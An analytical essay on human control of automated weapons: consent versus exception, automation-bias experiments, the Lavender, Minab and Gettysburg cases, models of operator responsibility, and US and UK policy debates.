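The 12 operators made eight wrongful shots, seven of them in the busier session. The manual group made the most, and the management-by-exception group made more than the passive and active groups. Mitchell and colleagues attribute the management-by-exception group's errors to complacency and possibly to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. They thought these operators saw firing as the computer's job and were reluctant to interfere. Cummings and Mitchell list automation bias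 among the study's conclusions. They advise against management by exception where a mistaken action would have very serious consequences, such as releasing a weapon, but think it may suit reconnaissance.

The evidence for automation bias is weak. The differences between the groups were far from statistically significant (*p* = 0.878). If the versions were equally good, chance alone would produce differences at least this large about 88 per cent of the time. Automation bias also cannot explain why people who fired by hand made the most mistakes. Mitchell and colleagues attribute those mistakes to heavy workload and to a screen-scanning routine that had become automatic. Both explanations are plausible, but the researchers arrived at them after seeing the results.

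The three operators in the management-by-exception group also correctly cancelled an arming or firing action 13 times. They used the veto box for only five of these. For the other eight, they removed the target from the drone's plan, which took more steps. Mitchell and colleagues see this as a sign that the operators understood the situation and were not just clicking on boxes. An operator who can intervene only by answering a countdown would not have that second option.

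The task was easier than an air-defence crew's in one important way, because a message told participants when a target was invalid. Wrongful shots occurred when participants failed to act on that message in time. The Patriot crews of 2003 received no such message about the aircraft they shot down. Operators who have to find errors themselves would probably miss more of them, so the experiment may well understate how often a veto goes unused.

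### When people or software choose the level

Later US Air Force experiments let the level of automation change during a session. They mostly tested these changes, so they are not a straightforward comparison of consent and exception. The task that changed level was image analysis and involved no weapons. The experiments do show how an operator might come to work under one arrangement or the other.

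In one experiment, participants could choose the level of automation themselves. Ruff and Calhoun report that this choice correlated very strongly with personality, with highly extraverted people choosing management by exception and less extraverted people choosing management by consent. If weapon crews who could set their own mode did the same, the default might depend partly on who was on shift. A single laboratory experiment with images is weak evidence that they would, but it is a reason for commanders to set the mode themselves.

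In other experiments, software raised the level of automation when a participant's performance fell and lowered it when performance recovered. The first version raised the level more often than it lowered it. Participants tended to perform well at high levels, and Ruff and Calhoun think this made it harder to meet the thresholds for lowering the level. The researchers changed the thresholds to favour lower levels, and the new version still improved speed and accuracy on the image task compared with a fixed level.

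Even that benefit has an uncertain cause. In an experiment with 24 participants, a group whose automation level changed on a timer did about as well as a group whose level changed with performance, so the changes themselves may have kept people alert. For a weapon, such a scheme would be another case of system-invoked authority.

Ruff and Calhoun also found that people did better when two linked tasks had similar levels of automation than when one was highly automated and the other was not. They suspect that people with mixed levels lost track of what the software would do by itself and what they had to do themselves. The tactical director in Hawley's account of the F/A-18 shootdown made this kind of error when he readied launchers whose batteries were in automatic mode.

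### What groups of three can support

Small experiments can reveal ways operators fail, such as leaving a drone to circle for seven minutes. They are much less useful for comparing how often operators fail under two arrangements, especially when the failure is rare.

In the four-drone experiment, for example, each group had three people with five chances each to make a wrongful shot, or 15 chances in total. If one group had made no wrongful shots, another would have needed at least five for the difference to be significant at the 5 per cent level on a standard test (Fisher's exact test). That is one wrongful shot in every three chances, and all 12 participants together made only eight. The experiment would almost certainly not have detected an increase in the rate of wrongful shots from 10 to 20 per cent, which would matter a great deal to anyone flying near a missile battery.

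To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting such an increase, an experiment would need about 200 opportunities for a wrongful shot under each arrangement. At five opportunities per person, that means 40 operators under consent and another 40 under exception. This calculation treats every opportunity as independent, but a careless operator is likely to make several mistakes, so the experiment would need more people.

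The participants also differed from weapon crews. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that theirs were not experts and that much more training could change the results considerably, especially by reducing the delays from lost awareness. The effect of training on wrongful shots is harder to predict. An experienced operator may read the screen faster and recognise more signs of a mistake, but she may also trust the system more after seeing it be right hundreds of times. Porat and colleagues recruited experienced military operators, but only five for their first study, and they did not compare consent with exception.

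The experiment also differed from a Patriot crew's work in pace and stakes. The four-drone sessions lasted half an hour and were full of events, and the best performer won $50. A Patriot crew may wait all night for a single track, and then has to judge it knowing that either choice could kill someone. The experiment is a fair guide to how operators use a veto when they are busy handling several shots at once, but it did not test how they would use one after hours in which nothing happened.

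## How approval becomes a formality

Requiring a person to approve each shot does not ensure that they judge the target first. Billings, who leaned towards management by consent for airliners, wanted research on how to keep pilots' consent from becoming perfunctory. When two researchers later tested management by consent, trained pilots often agreed to actions they should have refused. Something similar may have happened in recent wars, although the public evidence is much weaker.

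### Thirty pilots and eight descents

In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) had 30 Boeing 757 pilots fly eight descents while responding to clearances, which are air traffic controllers' instructions on route, height and speed. The automation proposed actions to carry out the clearances, and the pilots could reject them. Each descent contained a conflict that should have led a pilot to object. Sometimes the clearance contained incompatible goals, and sometimes it made sense but the automation carried it out wrongly.

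The pilots often missed the conflicts, especially under time pressure, and so failed to stop the automation. They did particularly badly when the fault lay in how the automation carried out a clearance, and worst when it did more than they expected. Olson and Sarter blame poor feedback from the aircraft's systems and the pilots' difficulty predicting what those systems would do.

*Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001) describes how automation can make changes the pilot has not agreed to. When a 757 pilot enters a new landing runway, the flight computer also deletes the altitude limits stored for the descent. Its designers reasoned that a new runway often means landing from the opposite direction, which makes the old limits useless. But if the pilot is only moving to a parallel runway, controllers still expect the aircraft to obey those limits. According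 to Olson, pilots of highly automated aircraft often miss such extra changes because they mostly check for the ones they expect. The tactical director in Hawley's account of the F/A-18 shootdown had a similar problem, because his order to ready the launchers also released a shot.

Olson gives further results from a 1999 simulator study, probably the same experiment. Nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened the screen page with the information they needed still missed the error, because the page was cluttered with similar-looking numbers.

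A related conference paper, Olson and Sarter (1999), *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems*, also covers data link, which sends clearances to the cockpit as digital messages. Pilots whose system loaded these messages straight into the aircraft's automation were less likely to notice an instruction to "descend" to an altitude above them. When the aircraft unexpectedly climbed, some of them wasted time looking for a fault in the autopilot.

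Pilots with 600 to 1,500 hours on their type of aircraft were the least likely to notice when the data-link automation behaved inappropriately. Olson suggests they had forgotten some of their initial training but did not yet have enough experience to make up for it. He also cites research in which a second crew member caught relatively few errors because both people had much the same understanding of the aircraft and its automation. A rule that two people must approve a shot could fail for the same reason if both see the same wrong label.

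The experiment tested consent alone, so it does not show that the pilots would have done better under management by exception. It may also overstate how well consent works, because every descent contained a conflict, and a pilot who caught one had reason to look for the next. In ordinary flying, where nearly every proposal is sound, pilots would probably be less suspicious.

### What pilots prefer when time is short

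In *Automation management strategies*, Olson and Sarter also surveyed 206 airline pilots about the two arrangements and full automation. The pilots strongly preferred management by consent, most often because it kept them in control. But their preference shifted towards management by exception when time was short, workload was high, or the task was not critical. Automation had surprised 78.2 per cent of them at some point.

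Time pressure thus made pilots less keen on giving consent and, in the experiment, worse at it. They may have been less keen because they recognised that an approval they have no time to consider adds little except work. By the survey's conditions, a crew under attack has little time and a lot to do, which favours management by exception, but few tasks are more critical than deciding whom to shoot, which favours management by consent.

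An operator who would prefer management by exception but has to work under management by consent can easily approve every proposal as soon as it appears. The equipment still requires her permission, but the computer's label now determines the result, as it would under management by exception if she never used her veto.

### Why people accept a recommendation

Along with haste, automation bias also helps explain why approval becomes a formality, since a person can accept a recommendation instead of finding and weighing the evidence. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) distinguish errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert, from errors of commission, in which a person follows a machine's wrong advice, such as by approving an invalid target.

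Mary Cummings, who worked on the four-drone experiment, had already addressed the problem in a 2004 paper on automation bias in time-critical decision aids. Such aids are most attractive when people have no time to work out an answer themselves, but then they also have no time to check the aid's answer. In an earlier study that Olson describes, a flight-planning aid sometimes ignored where dangerous weather was heading, and pilots often followed its risky suggestions anyway.

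Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, wrote that most experiments on automation bias were small and American, and that few concerned military uses. They tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Respondents looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with 7 or 10 seconds each and pictures that hid some of the aircraft's features.

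In most rounds, respondents gave an answer and then received a recommendation, supposedly from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. They could keep their answer or switch. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was right, and whether its source had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested.

Respondents switched their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with a recommendation, but this understates how readily they deferred to the aid. If half the recommendations were right and half wrong, about half would have contradicted the respondent's first answer, regardless of skill. Assuming that respondents hardly ever switched when the aid agreed with them, they switched in nearly half of the disagreements.

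The description of the aid had little effect. Calling the algorithm extensively tested raised the switching rate by less than 2 percentage points, while the harder rounds raised it by about 3. Knowledge and experience of AI made a larger difference. When the aid was an algorithm, the predicted chance of switching was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, peaked at 25 per cent for those with a little more, and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most.

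Some of the advice was right, so switching was not always a mistake. The respondents averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of 5 when practising, barely better than guessing. Someone who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice, so the 23 per cent includes sensible deference as well as bias.

#### Cadets and civilians

Trained soldiers might behave differently. In 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026).

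The cadets switched roughly 60 per cent as often as the civilians. The rates were 14 against 23 per cent in the paper's summary statistics and 6.5 against 11.6 per cent in its main comparison. The cadets also paid more attention to testing. They switched in 8.5 per cent of cases when the source was well tested and 4.6 per cent when it was not, while testing made almost no difference to how often the civilians switched. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust in decision aids was better calibrated, and suggest that military education may help.

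The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77 per cent correct in practice against the civilians' 52 per cent, so they needed less advice. But skill probably does not explain the whole gap, because in Horowitz and Kahn's results each extra correct answer in practice went with a fall in switching of less than 1 percentage point. Other differences are harder to rule out. The civilians took the test in 2022, before AI tools became so widespread, and the cadets were volunteers from one academy.

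For weapons, it matters more that respondents in both experiments had to commit to their own answer before they saw the recommendation. An operator under management by consent usually starts from the computer's proposal and may never form a separate view. Neither experiment measured how often people approve a wrong proposal when they see it first.

### Lavender and the 20-second check

The best-known claim of perfunctory approval in war concerns Lavender, an AI system that Israel's army has used in Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call reported that intelligence officers spent about 20 seconds on each person the system marked as a suspected militant. The officers, who spoke anonymously, said they mostly used the time to confirm that the target was a man.

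The army denied using AI to identify militants. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. In both accounts a person approves the target, but they differ on what that person did beforehand. Twenty seconds may be enough to tell a man from a woman, but it is hardly enough to read the intelligence on why the system marked him, which is where a mistaken label would show.

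Later writers also disagree. Kahn and colleagues consider the claim about seconds-long decisions "likely incorrect", based on a news report from later in 2024. They think Israel's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence its commanders were willing to accept. The Cipher Brief, by contrast, treats rubber-stamping in Gaza as already observed. Both address the question only in passing, and neither offers enough evidence to settle it.

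If Kahn and colleagues are right, longer checks might not have changed much. Suppose a commander accepts any target with at least a 90 per cent chance of being a militant. Even if the percentages are accurate, one in ten people rated at exactly 90 per cent is not a militant, and an officer who carefully checks each target against the standard will still approve them. The important decision is then the choice of threshold, which somebody made before the officer saw the target.

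### Maven and the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the city of Minab. The strike killed 123 children, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The Pentagon has investigated but not published its findings. Most of what is known about them comes from officials who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg, and other outlets have relayed its report.

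The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound, and the main targeting database still listed it as a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite images had long shown new walls, separate entrances and a playground. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* adds that an analyst had noted some of the changes in 2019, but in a system that was not connected to that database.

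Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, said that people kept final authority over what to strike and when. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision in Minab, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Cooper was describing the general procedure, and Petraeus was giving an informed opinion from outside the operation, so neither statement shows what the person who approved the Minab strike looked at.

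The anonymous officials describe a review with little time and few people. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that staff took hours to prepare target lists in earlier conflicts. Before this attack, they did much of the work in minutes with Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines satellite images with other intelligence. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Nobody from the Pentagon's teams for reducing civilian harm had reviewed the Minab site.

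Some Central Command staff also expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Staff who relied on Maven for this check could mistake the lack of a warning for evidence that the data was sound, which is an error of omission. Such a check seems to have been feasible. Palantir later added tools that re-examine the intelligence behind a target, and a person familiar with them told Bloomberg that they had already found anomalies.

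AI's role in choosing the target is still disputed. EconoTimes says Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site. The New Indian Express stresses that the reporting does not establish that an AI system decided on its own to attack a school, and traces the problem to the outdated record Maven was using. Both accounts could be true, because software can recommend a target based on an entry that a person failed to update. The evidence that the entry was outdated is stronger than the evidence that the software made an error of its own.

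Maven's speed may have another drawback, because it lets fewer people do the work. Kahn and colleagues report that a US Army corps using Maven needed only 20 people to match a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000. A smaller staff leaves fewer people who might know that a compound has become a school, although most of those 2,000 would never have studied any given site.

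The time pressure in Minab also differed from a Patriot crew's. The crew has to decide before a ballistic missile arrives, while the building in Minab was not going to move. Officials traced the rush to the Trump administration's order for an overwhelming opening assault. Commanders may have good reasons to hit many sites before an enemy can respond, but they could have held back one doubtful building until someone had looked at a recent picture of it.

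### Twelve thousand targets a week in Ukraine

Livingstone (2026) reports in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* that a Ukrainian who develops drones sees the bombing of the school in Minab as an example of a known risk with partly autonomous weapons. In Ukraine, the worry centres on Avengers, the platform that gives people up to 12,000 targets a week to validate. Ukrainian officials insist that the platform filters information for human judgement and does not replace that judgement. The Cipher Brief asks when validation becomes a fiction, with exhausted analysts approving proposals they cannot properly re-evaluate.

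The number of targets is not enough to answer that question. Twelve thousand a week is one every 50 seconds, day and night, which is too many for one person to check. If each check took 5 minutes, 25 analysts working 40 hours a week could do the 1,000 hours of work. An army at war could find that many analysts, but whether they could do the job well depends on how tired they are, how clear the footage is, and whether they can ask for another look.

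Analysts are under pressure to approve strikes quickly. According to The Cipher Brief, cheap drones and automated identification have cut the time from spotting a target to striking it from days to minutes, and front-line units have only 50 to 60 per cent of their authorised strength. An analyst who takes too long can lose a vehicle that moves within minutes. Scarce munitions, however, encourage more careful review, because a unit that can't strike everything on its list has to compare the targets and choose, which requires more thought than approving each one as it arrives.

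The Cipher Brief's opinion piece warns of rubber-stamping in Ukraine but does not document a case. It describes conditions in which approval could easily become a formality. It does not show how often that has happened or how many wrong targets people have caught.

### The USS *Gettysburg*

People can also approve a bad shot without deferring to a machine. In December 2024 the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down an F/A-18 from the carrier *Harry S. Truman* over the Red Sea and narrowly missed another. Seck (2025) reports in *Five minutes of chaos* that the Navy's investigation found the incident entirely avoidable. The shot resulted from a rapid series of missteps, which followed a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment.

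Conservative Free Press' *Navy's Shocking Mistake* adds details that fit Seck's account, though they deserve some caution because the website is partisan. The crew mistook the returning jets for anti-ship missiles fired by the Houthis, the Yemeni movement that had been attacking ships for months. The cruiser's equipment for identifying friendly aircraft and sharing their positions had badly degraded. The two airmen in the jet that was hit ejected safely, and the missile aimed at the other jet passed within feet of it.

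In this case the Navy treated the shot as a human decision and called it "wrong when measured across the totality of information available", which implies that there was enough information aboard the ship to avoid the mistake. The finding about failed equipment complicates this, because the less the crew could trust their identification systems, the harder it was to put the remaining information together in time. Seck writes that by the time commanders saw what was happening, it was too late to use "Bittersweet", the Navy's word for warning of possible friendly fire.

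The case is weak evidence of automation bias, because a crew that has fought off real missiles may expect more of them whatever its computer recommends. The crew of another US cruiser, the *Vincennes*, made the opposite error in 1988, when it shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected its output under extreme stress. They class this as algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is reliable. Requiring approval lets an operator correct the machine, but also overrule it when it is right.

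### What consent still prevents

Even when review is poor, management by consent still prevents the weapon from firing if the operator does not respond. An operator may approve every target she reaches, but the weapon will not fire at those she never gets to.

Management by consent gives less protection as approval becomes more automatic. In the earlier example, 20 of 1,000 proposed targets were invalid. Suppose the operator checks none of the proposals. Under management by exception she vetoes nothing, so the weapon fires at all 20 invalid targets. Under management by consent, if she answers 60 per cent of proposals in time and approves each one, it fires at 12. But she can answer much faster without checking. If she approves 95 per cent of proposals in time, the weapon fires at 19.

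According to Conservative Free Press, the crew also tracked a third friendly aircraft as a threat on the night of the *Gettysburg* incident but did not engage it. Under management by exception, the safety of an aircraft in that position would depend on the crew vetoing the attack in time, and this crew had already mistaken two friendly jets for missiles.

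## Who is responsible for a shot nobody vetoed

When a weapon fires because its operator did not veto the shot, she has not ordered it, but her superiors may still hold her accountable because she had the power to veto it. Whether that is fair depends on whether a power to intervene counts as human control.

"Responsible" also has several meanings. In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018), Douer and Meyer, engineers at Tel Aviv University, distinguish a person's assigned duties, her causal contribution to an outcome, her legal liability and her moral responsibility. An operator with a veto has a duty to stop bad shots, but Douer and Meyer argue that she may have very little influence over what the weapon does, and they propose a way to measure that influence.

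### Measuring the operator's share

Their measure asks how well an observer could predict the weapon's behaviour from the machine's output alone. If the machine's label always settles whether the weapon fires, the operator's share of causal responsibility is zero. If the label gives no clue, her share is 100 per cent. For a weapon that labels objects as targets or non-targets, the formula is:

share = *H*(*Z*|*Y*) / *H*(*Z*)

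*Y* is the machine's label and *Z* is whether the weapon fires. *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 0 for an outcome that is certain and 1 for the toss of a fair coin. The top line is the uncertainty about firing that remains once the label is known, and the bottom line is the uncertainty before the label is known.

Suppose a system labels 200 of 1,000 objects hostile. The operator lets the weapon fire at 180 of them, rejects the other 20, and never fires at an object labelled harmless. With 180 shots per 1,000 objects, the entropy of the firing decision, *H*(*Z*), is 0.68 bits. Once the label is known, the decision is certain for the 800 objects labelled harmless. The 90–10 split among those labelled hostile has an entropy of 0.47 bits, and because they make up a fifth of the total, *H*(*Z*|*Y*) is 0.094 bits. The operator's share is 0.094/0.68, or 14 per cent.

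| Shots at the 200 objects labelled hostile | Operator's share |
|---|---|
| 200 | 0% |
| 180 | 14% |
| 100 | 43% |
| 20 | 66% |

To predict the operator's share of responsibility before anyone has used a weapon, Douer and Meyer calculate what a perfectly rational operator would do. The calculation depends on how common real targets are, how well the machine can recognise them, how well the operator can recognise them from her own information, and how serious each possible error is compared with the others. In their example, where a fifth of the objects are real targets, her share falls below 20 per cent when the machine is more than twice as good as she is at telling targets from other objects. It is close to zero when the machine is more than three times as good.

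When the operator and the machine are equally good, her share of the responsibility is 40 to 60 per cent if both are accurate and 60 to 80 per cent if both are poor, since a poor machine gives her little reason to change her mind. Her share also rises when she and the machine's designers differ greatly on how serious different errors are. In one case where the machine was far better than she was, this difference raised her share from under 10 per cent to between 40 and 50 per cent.

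The Patriot crews of 2003 had almost no independent information about the tracks their system had labelled as missiles. Under the model, their share of responsibility would be near zero, whether they approved the shots or declined to stop them.

#### What the score leaves out

Douer and Meyer found that a human in the loop and a human on the loop can have the same share of responsibility, because in their model the operator always reaches a decision and the weapon always carries it out. They acknowledge that the model ignores time. But the formula gives odd results when operators can run out of time.

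Suppose the operator in the worked case decides on only 60 per cent of the hostile labels in time, and still rejects one in ten of those. Under management by exception, the weapon fires at 188 of the 200 objects and her share is 9 per cent. Under management by consent, it fires at 108 and her share is 40 per cent. Her judgements are identical in both cases, but her share is larger under consent because the formula counts the shots stopped by her slowness as her influence.

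The score also doesn't measure the quality of her judgement. An operator who tossed a coin over each hostile label would score 43 per cent. One who checked every label carefully and found them all correct would score zero, the same as someone who never looked at the screen. A low score is a warning that the operator may be adding nothing, but finding out requires other evidence, such as how she handles planted errors.

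An average over many shots does not settle who is responsible for one of them. Douer and Meyer describe an older measure for single past events. It sets a person's responsibility at 1/(*N* + 1), where *N* is the smallest number of other things that would have had to be different for her action to decide the outcome. If a veto would have stopped the shot, *N* is 0 and the operator who stayed silent has a responsibility of 1, the maximum. The same operator can therefore have a 14 per cent share of the weapon's behaviour over many shots and full responsibility for a particular one. An Army board took the single-event view when it recommended a reprimand for a missed abort after the F/A-18 loss.

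#### How people judge their own share

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested whether people behave as the model predicts. In two laboratory experiments, participants classified items with help from systems of differing accuracy. The model's predictions correlated strongly with how much participants actually contributed and with how responsible they felt. The main exception was that participants who were poor at the task and had a much better system relied on it too little and took on more responsibility than was optimal under the model.

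*Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation* put participants in pairs, in which one person did a task with an automated aid while the other watched. Both gave broadly similar estimates of the first person's share of the responsibility, but those doing the task tended to attribute bad outcomes to the system, and the observers did not take enough account of what the system could do. Investigators of a shootdown are in the observer's position. However, these were low-stakes classification tasks, and they did not test how people judge an outcome that followed from someone saying nothing.

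### Blame for the nearest person

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish gave the best-known account of how misplaced blame affects operators. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that when a highly automated system fails, the nearest human operator can absorb the moral and legal blame, even if that operator had little control over what happened, and this protects the technology and the institutions behind it.

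One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the plane. Accounts of the crash concentrated on the pilots' mistakes, but Elish stresses that automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand, and then returned control to them just when the sensors had failed. Management by exception makes a similar demand on a weapon's operator, who has to take over only when the machine has gone wrong.

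The Patriot cases support Elish's argument only in part. The recommended reprimand fits it well, but Central Command cleared the crew that shot down the Tornado and said the F/A-18 shootdown warranted no discipline. Institutions can also protect their operators by treating the event as a technical failure for which nobody is to blame. Her argument is better as a warning about who might be blamed than as a prediction of who will be.

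### Responsibility further up

One reply is that responsibility lies mainly with the people who chose the control mode, the rules of engagement and the staffing. They decide whether the weapon fires if the operator does nothing, and how long she has to respond. They also have time to think, which she may not have.

Staffing decisions limit in advance how long people can spend checking each target. RUSI's *Modern Targeting in European Militaries*, a paper from a British defence institute, quotes a European general who wants to identify 3,000 targets a day. At five minutes each, checking them would take 250 hours, or 32 people working eight-hour shifts. A commander who assigns ten people has limited each check to about a minute and a half. If one of the ten overlooks a school, a staffing decision made weeks earlier is part of the explanation.

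One difficulty with this reply is that responsibility further up is spread over many people. In the Tornado case, programmers wrote the criteria for recognising a missile, the Army trained crews to trust them, and commanders approved the rules of engagement. Each could say that the mistake would not have happened without the others. Another difficulty is that a military commander can be criminally liable for failing to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates, but an honest misidentification is usually not a crime, so the commander may have nothing to answer for in court. A state can owe reparation for an unlawful attack even if no individual is guilty.

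On the prior delegation view, whoever selected the mode had already handed over the decision to fire. That person is therefore responsible for the choice of default and for the errors it could be expected to produce. An operator who saw that a shot was wrong and had time to stop it is still responsible if she did nothing. But if she had no sign of a mistake, or too little time to act on one, it is hard to see what she should be responsible for beyond being on duty.

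### Critics of the timed veto

Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist and campaigner against autonomous weapons, thinks that a brief chance to veto an attack is not adequate control. In *Staying in the Loop* (2016), he sets out five levels of human supervision over attacks. At the first level, a person deliberates about a target before starting any attack. At the second, a person chooses from a list of targets that software has suggested. At the third, the software selects a target and a person must approve it. At the fourth, the person has only a limited time to veto the attack, and at the fifth, nobody is involved.

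Sharkey rejects the fourth level, arguing that a short countdown encourages automation bias and leaves no room for doubt or deliberation. He also objects on legal grounds. Under the law of armed conflict, an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian must presume that the person is one. A timed veto reverses this presumption, because the attack goes ahead if the operator is still in doubt when the countdown ends.

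This is a strong objection to using management by exception against people. It is weaker when the target is a ballistic missile, because the presumption of civilian status does not apply to a missile, but this assumes the system has identified the object correctly. Sharkey puts guns and interceptors that react to incoming munitions in a separate class. At the third level, he accepts a person's approval only if that person has the time and information to assess the target, so he would not regard a reflexive press of the button as control either.

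In *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), a study of how automation has changed air defence, Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts found that over several decades, states had given operators a role that was both minimal and impossible to perform. Operators mostly watch, but they are supposed to catch the machine's errors within seconds. Bode and Watts argue that to do this, operators would need to understand how the system makes its decisions, know enough about the situation around them, and be able to question a proposed target. Speed and complexity often prevent them from doing any of these.

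States never agreed that an operator's power to veto a shot was sufficient human control over air defence systems. They bought and operated the systems, and that practice gradually came to define what counts as acceptable human involvement. A government that wants similar arrangements for other weapons can then cite air defence as proof that supervised autonomy is normal.

Much of the evidence on what goes wrong comes from shootdowns, including the Patriot cases and the *Vincennes* incident of 1988. These failures can show how an operator loses control, but not how often this happens, since successful vetoes rarely become public. The *Vincennes* is also an awkward example because its crew had the power to decide and used it badly. The US Navy's investigation found that the ship's system correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but the crew took it for a descending fighter.

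### The case for supervised automatic defence

The opposing argument is about protecting people under attack. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology research office, notes that automatic air defences can identify and respond to threats faster than a human operator. Such systems have been in use for more than 20 years, and by one estimate 89 countries have them. Britain operates Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that protects ships from missiles in the last seconds before impact.

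If a crew had to approve each burst, Phalanx would often fire too late to save the ship. The same reasoning applies to defending a city against a salvo too large for the operators to keep up with. On this view, the commander exercises control when she decides to switch the system on, for how long, and in what airspace. The operator's power to shut it down is an additional safeguard, and it would be a mistake to judge it as the only one.

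Defenders can also point out that an overloaded operator who fails to approve an interception contributes to the resulting deaths as much as an operator who fails to veto a wrongful shot contributes to that shot. A rule that counts only the failure to veto as a failure of human control overlooks the failure to approve.

The argument is strongest for short-range defence against fast munitions, in places where friendly or civilian aircraft are unlikely to be. It doesn't cover every large attack. According to Outlook India (2026), Ukraine's defence ministry said in June that its new interceptor drones could carry out most of an interception by themselves, but only after an operator had selected the target and ordered the engagement. The Shahed-type drones they intercept fly at roughly 50 metres a second. If the radar in the earlier hypothetical case detects such a drone only 20 kilometres away,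 and the interceptor must meet it 10 kilometres out, the drone takes 200 seconds to reach the meeting point. Classification, the launch delay and the interceptor's flight take about 21 seconds of that, leaving the operator about 3 minutes. Against slow drones, a military can often keep management by consent by adding operators, so the case for management by exception there is partly about cost.

### The US directive

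US policy places weapons used under the two arrangements in different categories. Defense Department Directive 3000.09 defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The directive expressly includes "operator-supervised" weapons, which a person can override, in the autonomous category. Its current version dates from 25 January 2023, according to The Cove, an Australian Army website.

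Under the directive, a weapon managed by consent is normally classed as semi-autonomous, and one managed by exception as operator-supervised autonomous. The directive is clearer than most policies in not treating an unused veto as a human choice of target.

The directive's standard for supervision is looser than a veto over each shot. Operators must be able to intervene and terminate engagements before "unacceptable levels of damage occur". A weapon could meet this standard if its operator could stop it after the first wrongful shot but before the fifth. The directive also sets no minimum time for intervening, a gap that ARI's five-second proposal was meant to fill.

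Weapons in both categories must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Since this applies to autonomous weapons too, the judgement need not concern each target, and a commander can exercise it when deciding where and when to activate the system. Most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding. The directive exempts supervised ones that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or very large attacks, provided they target objects, not people. This exemption applies to much the same situations as the case for automatic defence.

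In autumn 2026, Outlook India still described the directive as the established US framework, but there was political pressure for more autonomy. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reported in June that the United States was pushing to use fully autonomous AI-guided weapons, while a senior special operations officer urged care to ensure that AI "will deliver violence only where we intend it to be delivered".

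### Britain's "context-appropriate" involvement

Since 2022, British policy has promised "context-appropriate human involvement" when weapons select and engage targets. *Lethal strikes without human approval* (2026) quotes a mid-2026 Financial Times report that some officials wanted to make this involvement optional. According to Semafor, one official told the newspaper that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop". Al Carns, the armed forces minister, said he always insisted on a human in the loop, but Vesti.bg's *Роботи с морал?*, a Bulgarian report on the debate, adds that he also wanted the ability to remove the person when necessary.

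The Italian technology site TecnoAndroid reports in *Armi autonome, il Regno Unito apre all'uccisione senza controllo umano* that the UK Ministry of Defence began reviewing its rules in February because it considered them out of date. The article also quotes the legal scholar Jessica Dorsey, who warned that less human oversight could put significant pressure on the law governing responsibility, predictability and the protection of civilians.

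The published policy requires only human "involvement", although Semafor described the proposal as lifting a requirement that humans always choose targets. Involvement could mean approving each target, holding a veto, or setting the area in which a weapon may search. *Killing By Code*, a briefing from the campaign group Drone Wars UK, calls the wording "vague to the point of meaninglessness". A weapon under management by exception might already comply, so officials could move from consent to exception without changing the policy. Making involvement optional would go further, because it would allow weapons that nobody could veto.

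David Omand, a former head of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, supports a move to management by exception. In 2014 he chaired a commission that doubted whether autonomous weapons could tell civilians from combatants. Vesti.bg reports that he now thinks AI could apply moral rules written by people, and that the speed of war will inevitably put humans "on" the loop. People would then make their main judgements when writing the rules, so Omand's case depends on whether they can write rules that cover the doubtful targets a person would have questioned.

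The official wording did not change during the year. After the November talks in Geneva, the defence minister Luke Pollard told Parliament that people must remain responsible and accountable for the use of force, and that weapons which detect, select and engage targets must provide for human involvement. UA.News' *UK backs UN work on autonomous weapons document* reports that his answer again used the phrase "context-appropriate".

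### The Geneva conference of November 2026

The talks took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Before the treaty's review conference, a group of government experts agreed on elements of a possible instrument on lethal autonomous weapons, but not on whether it should be binding. Human Rights Watch (2026) and other campaigners wanted states to spend a year negotiating a new protocol based on these elements.

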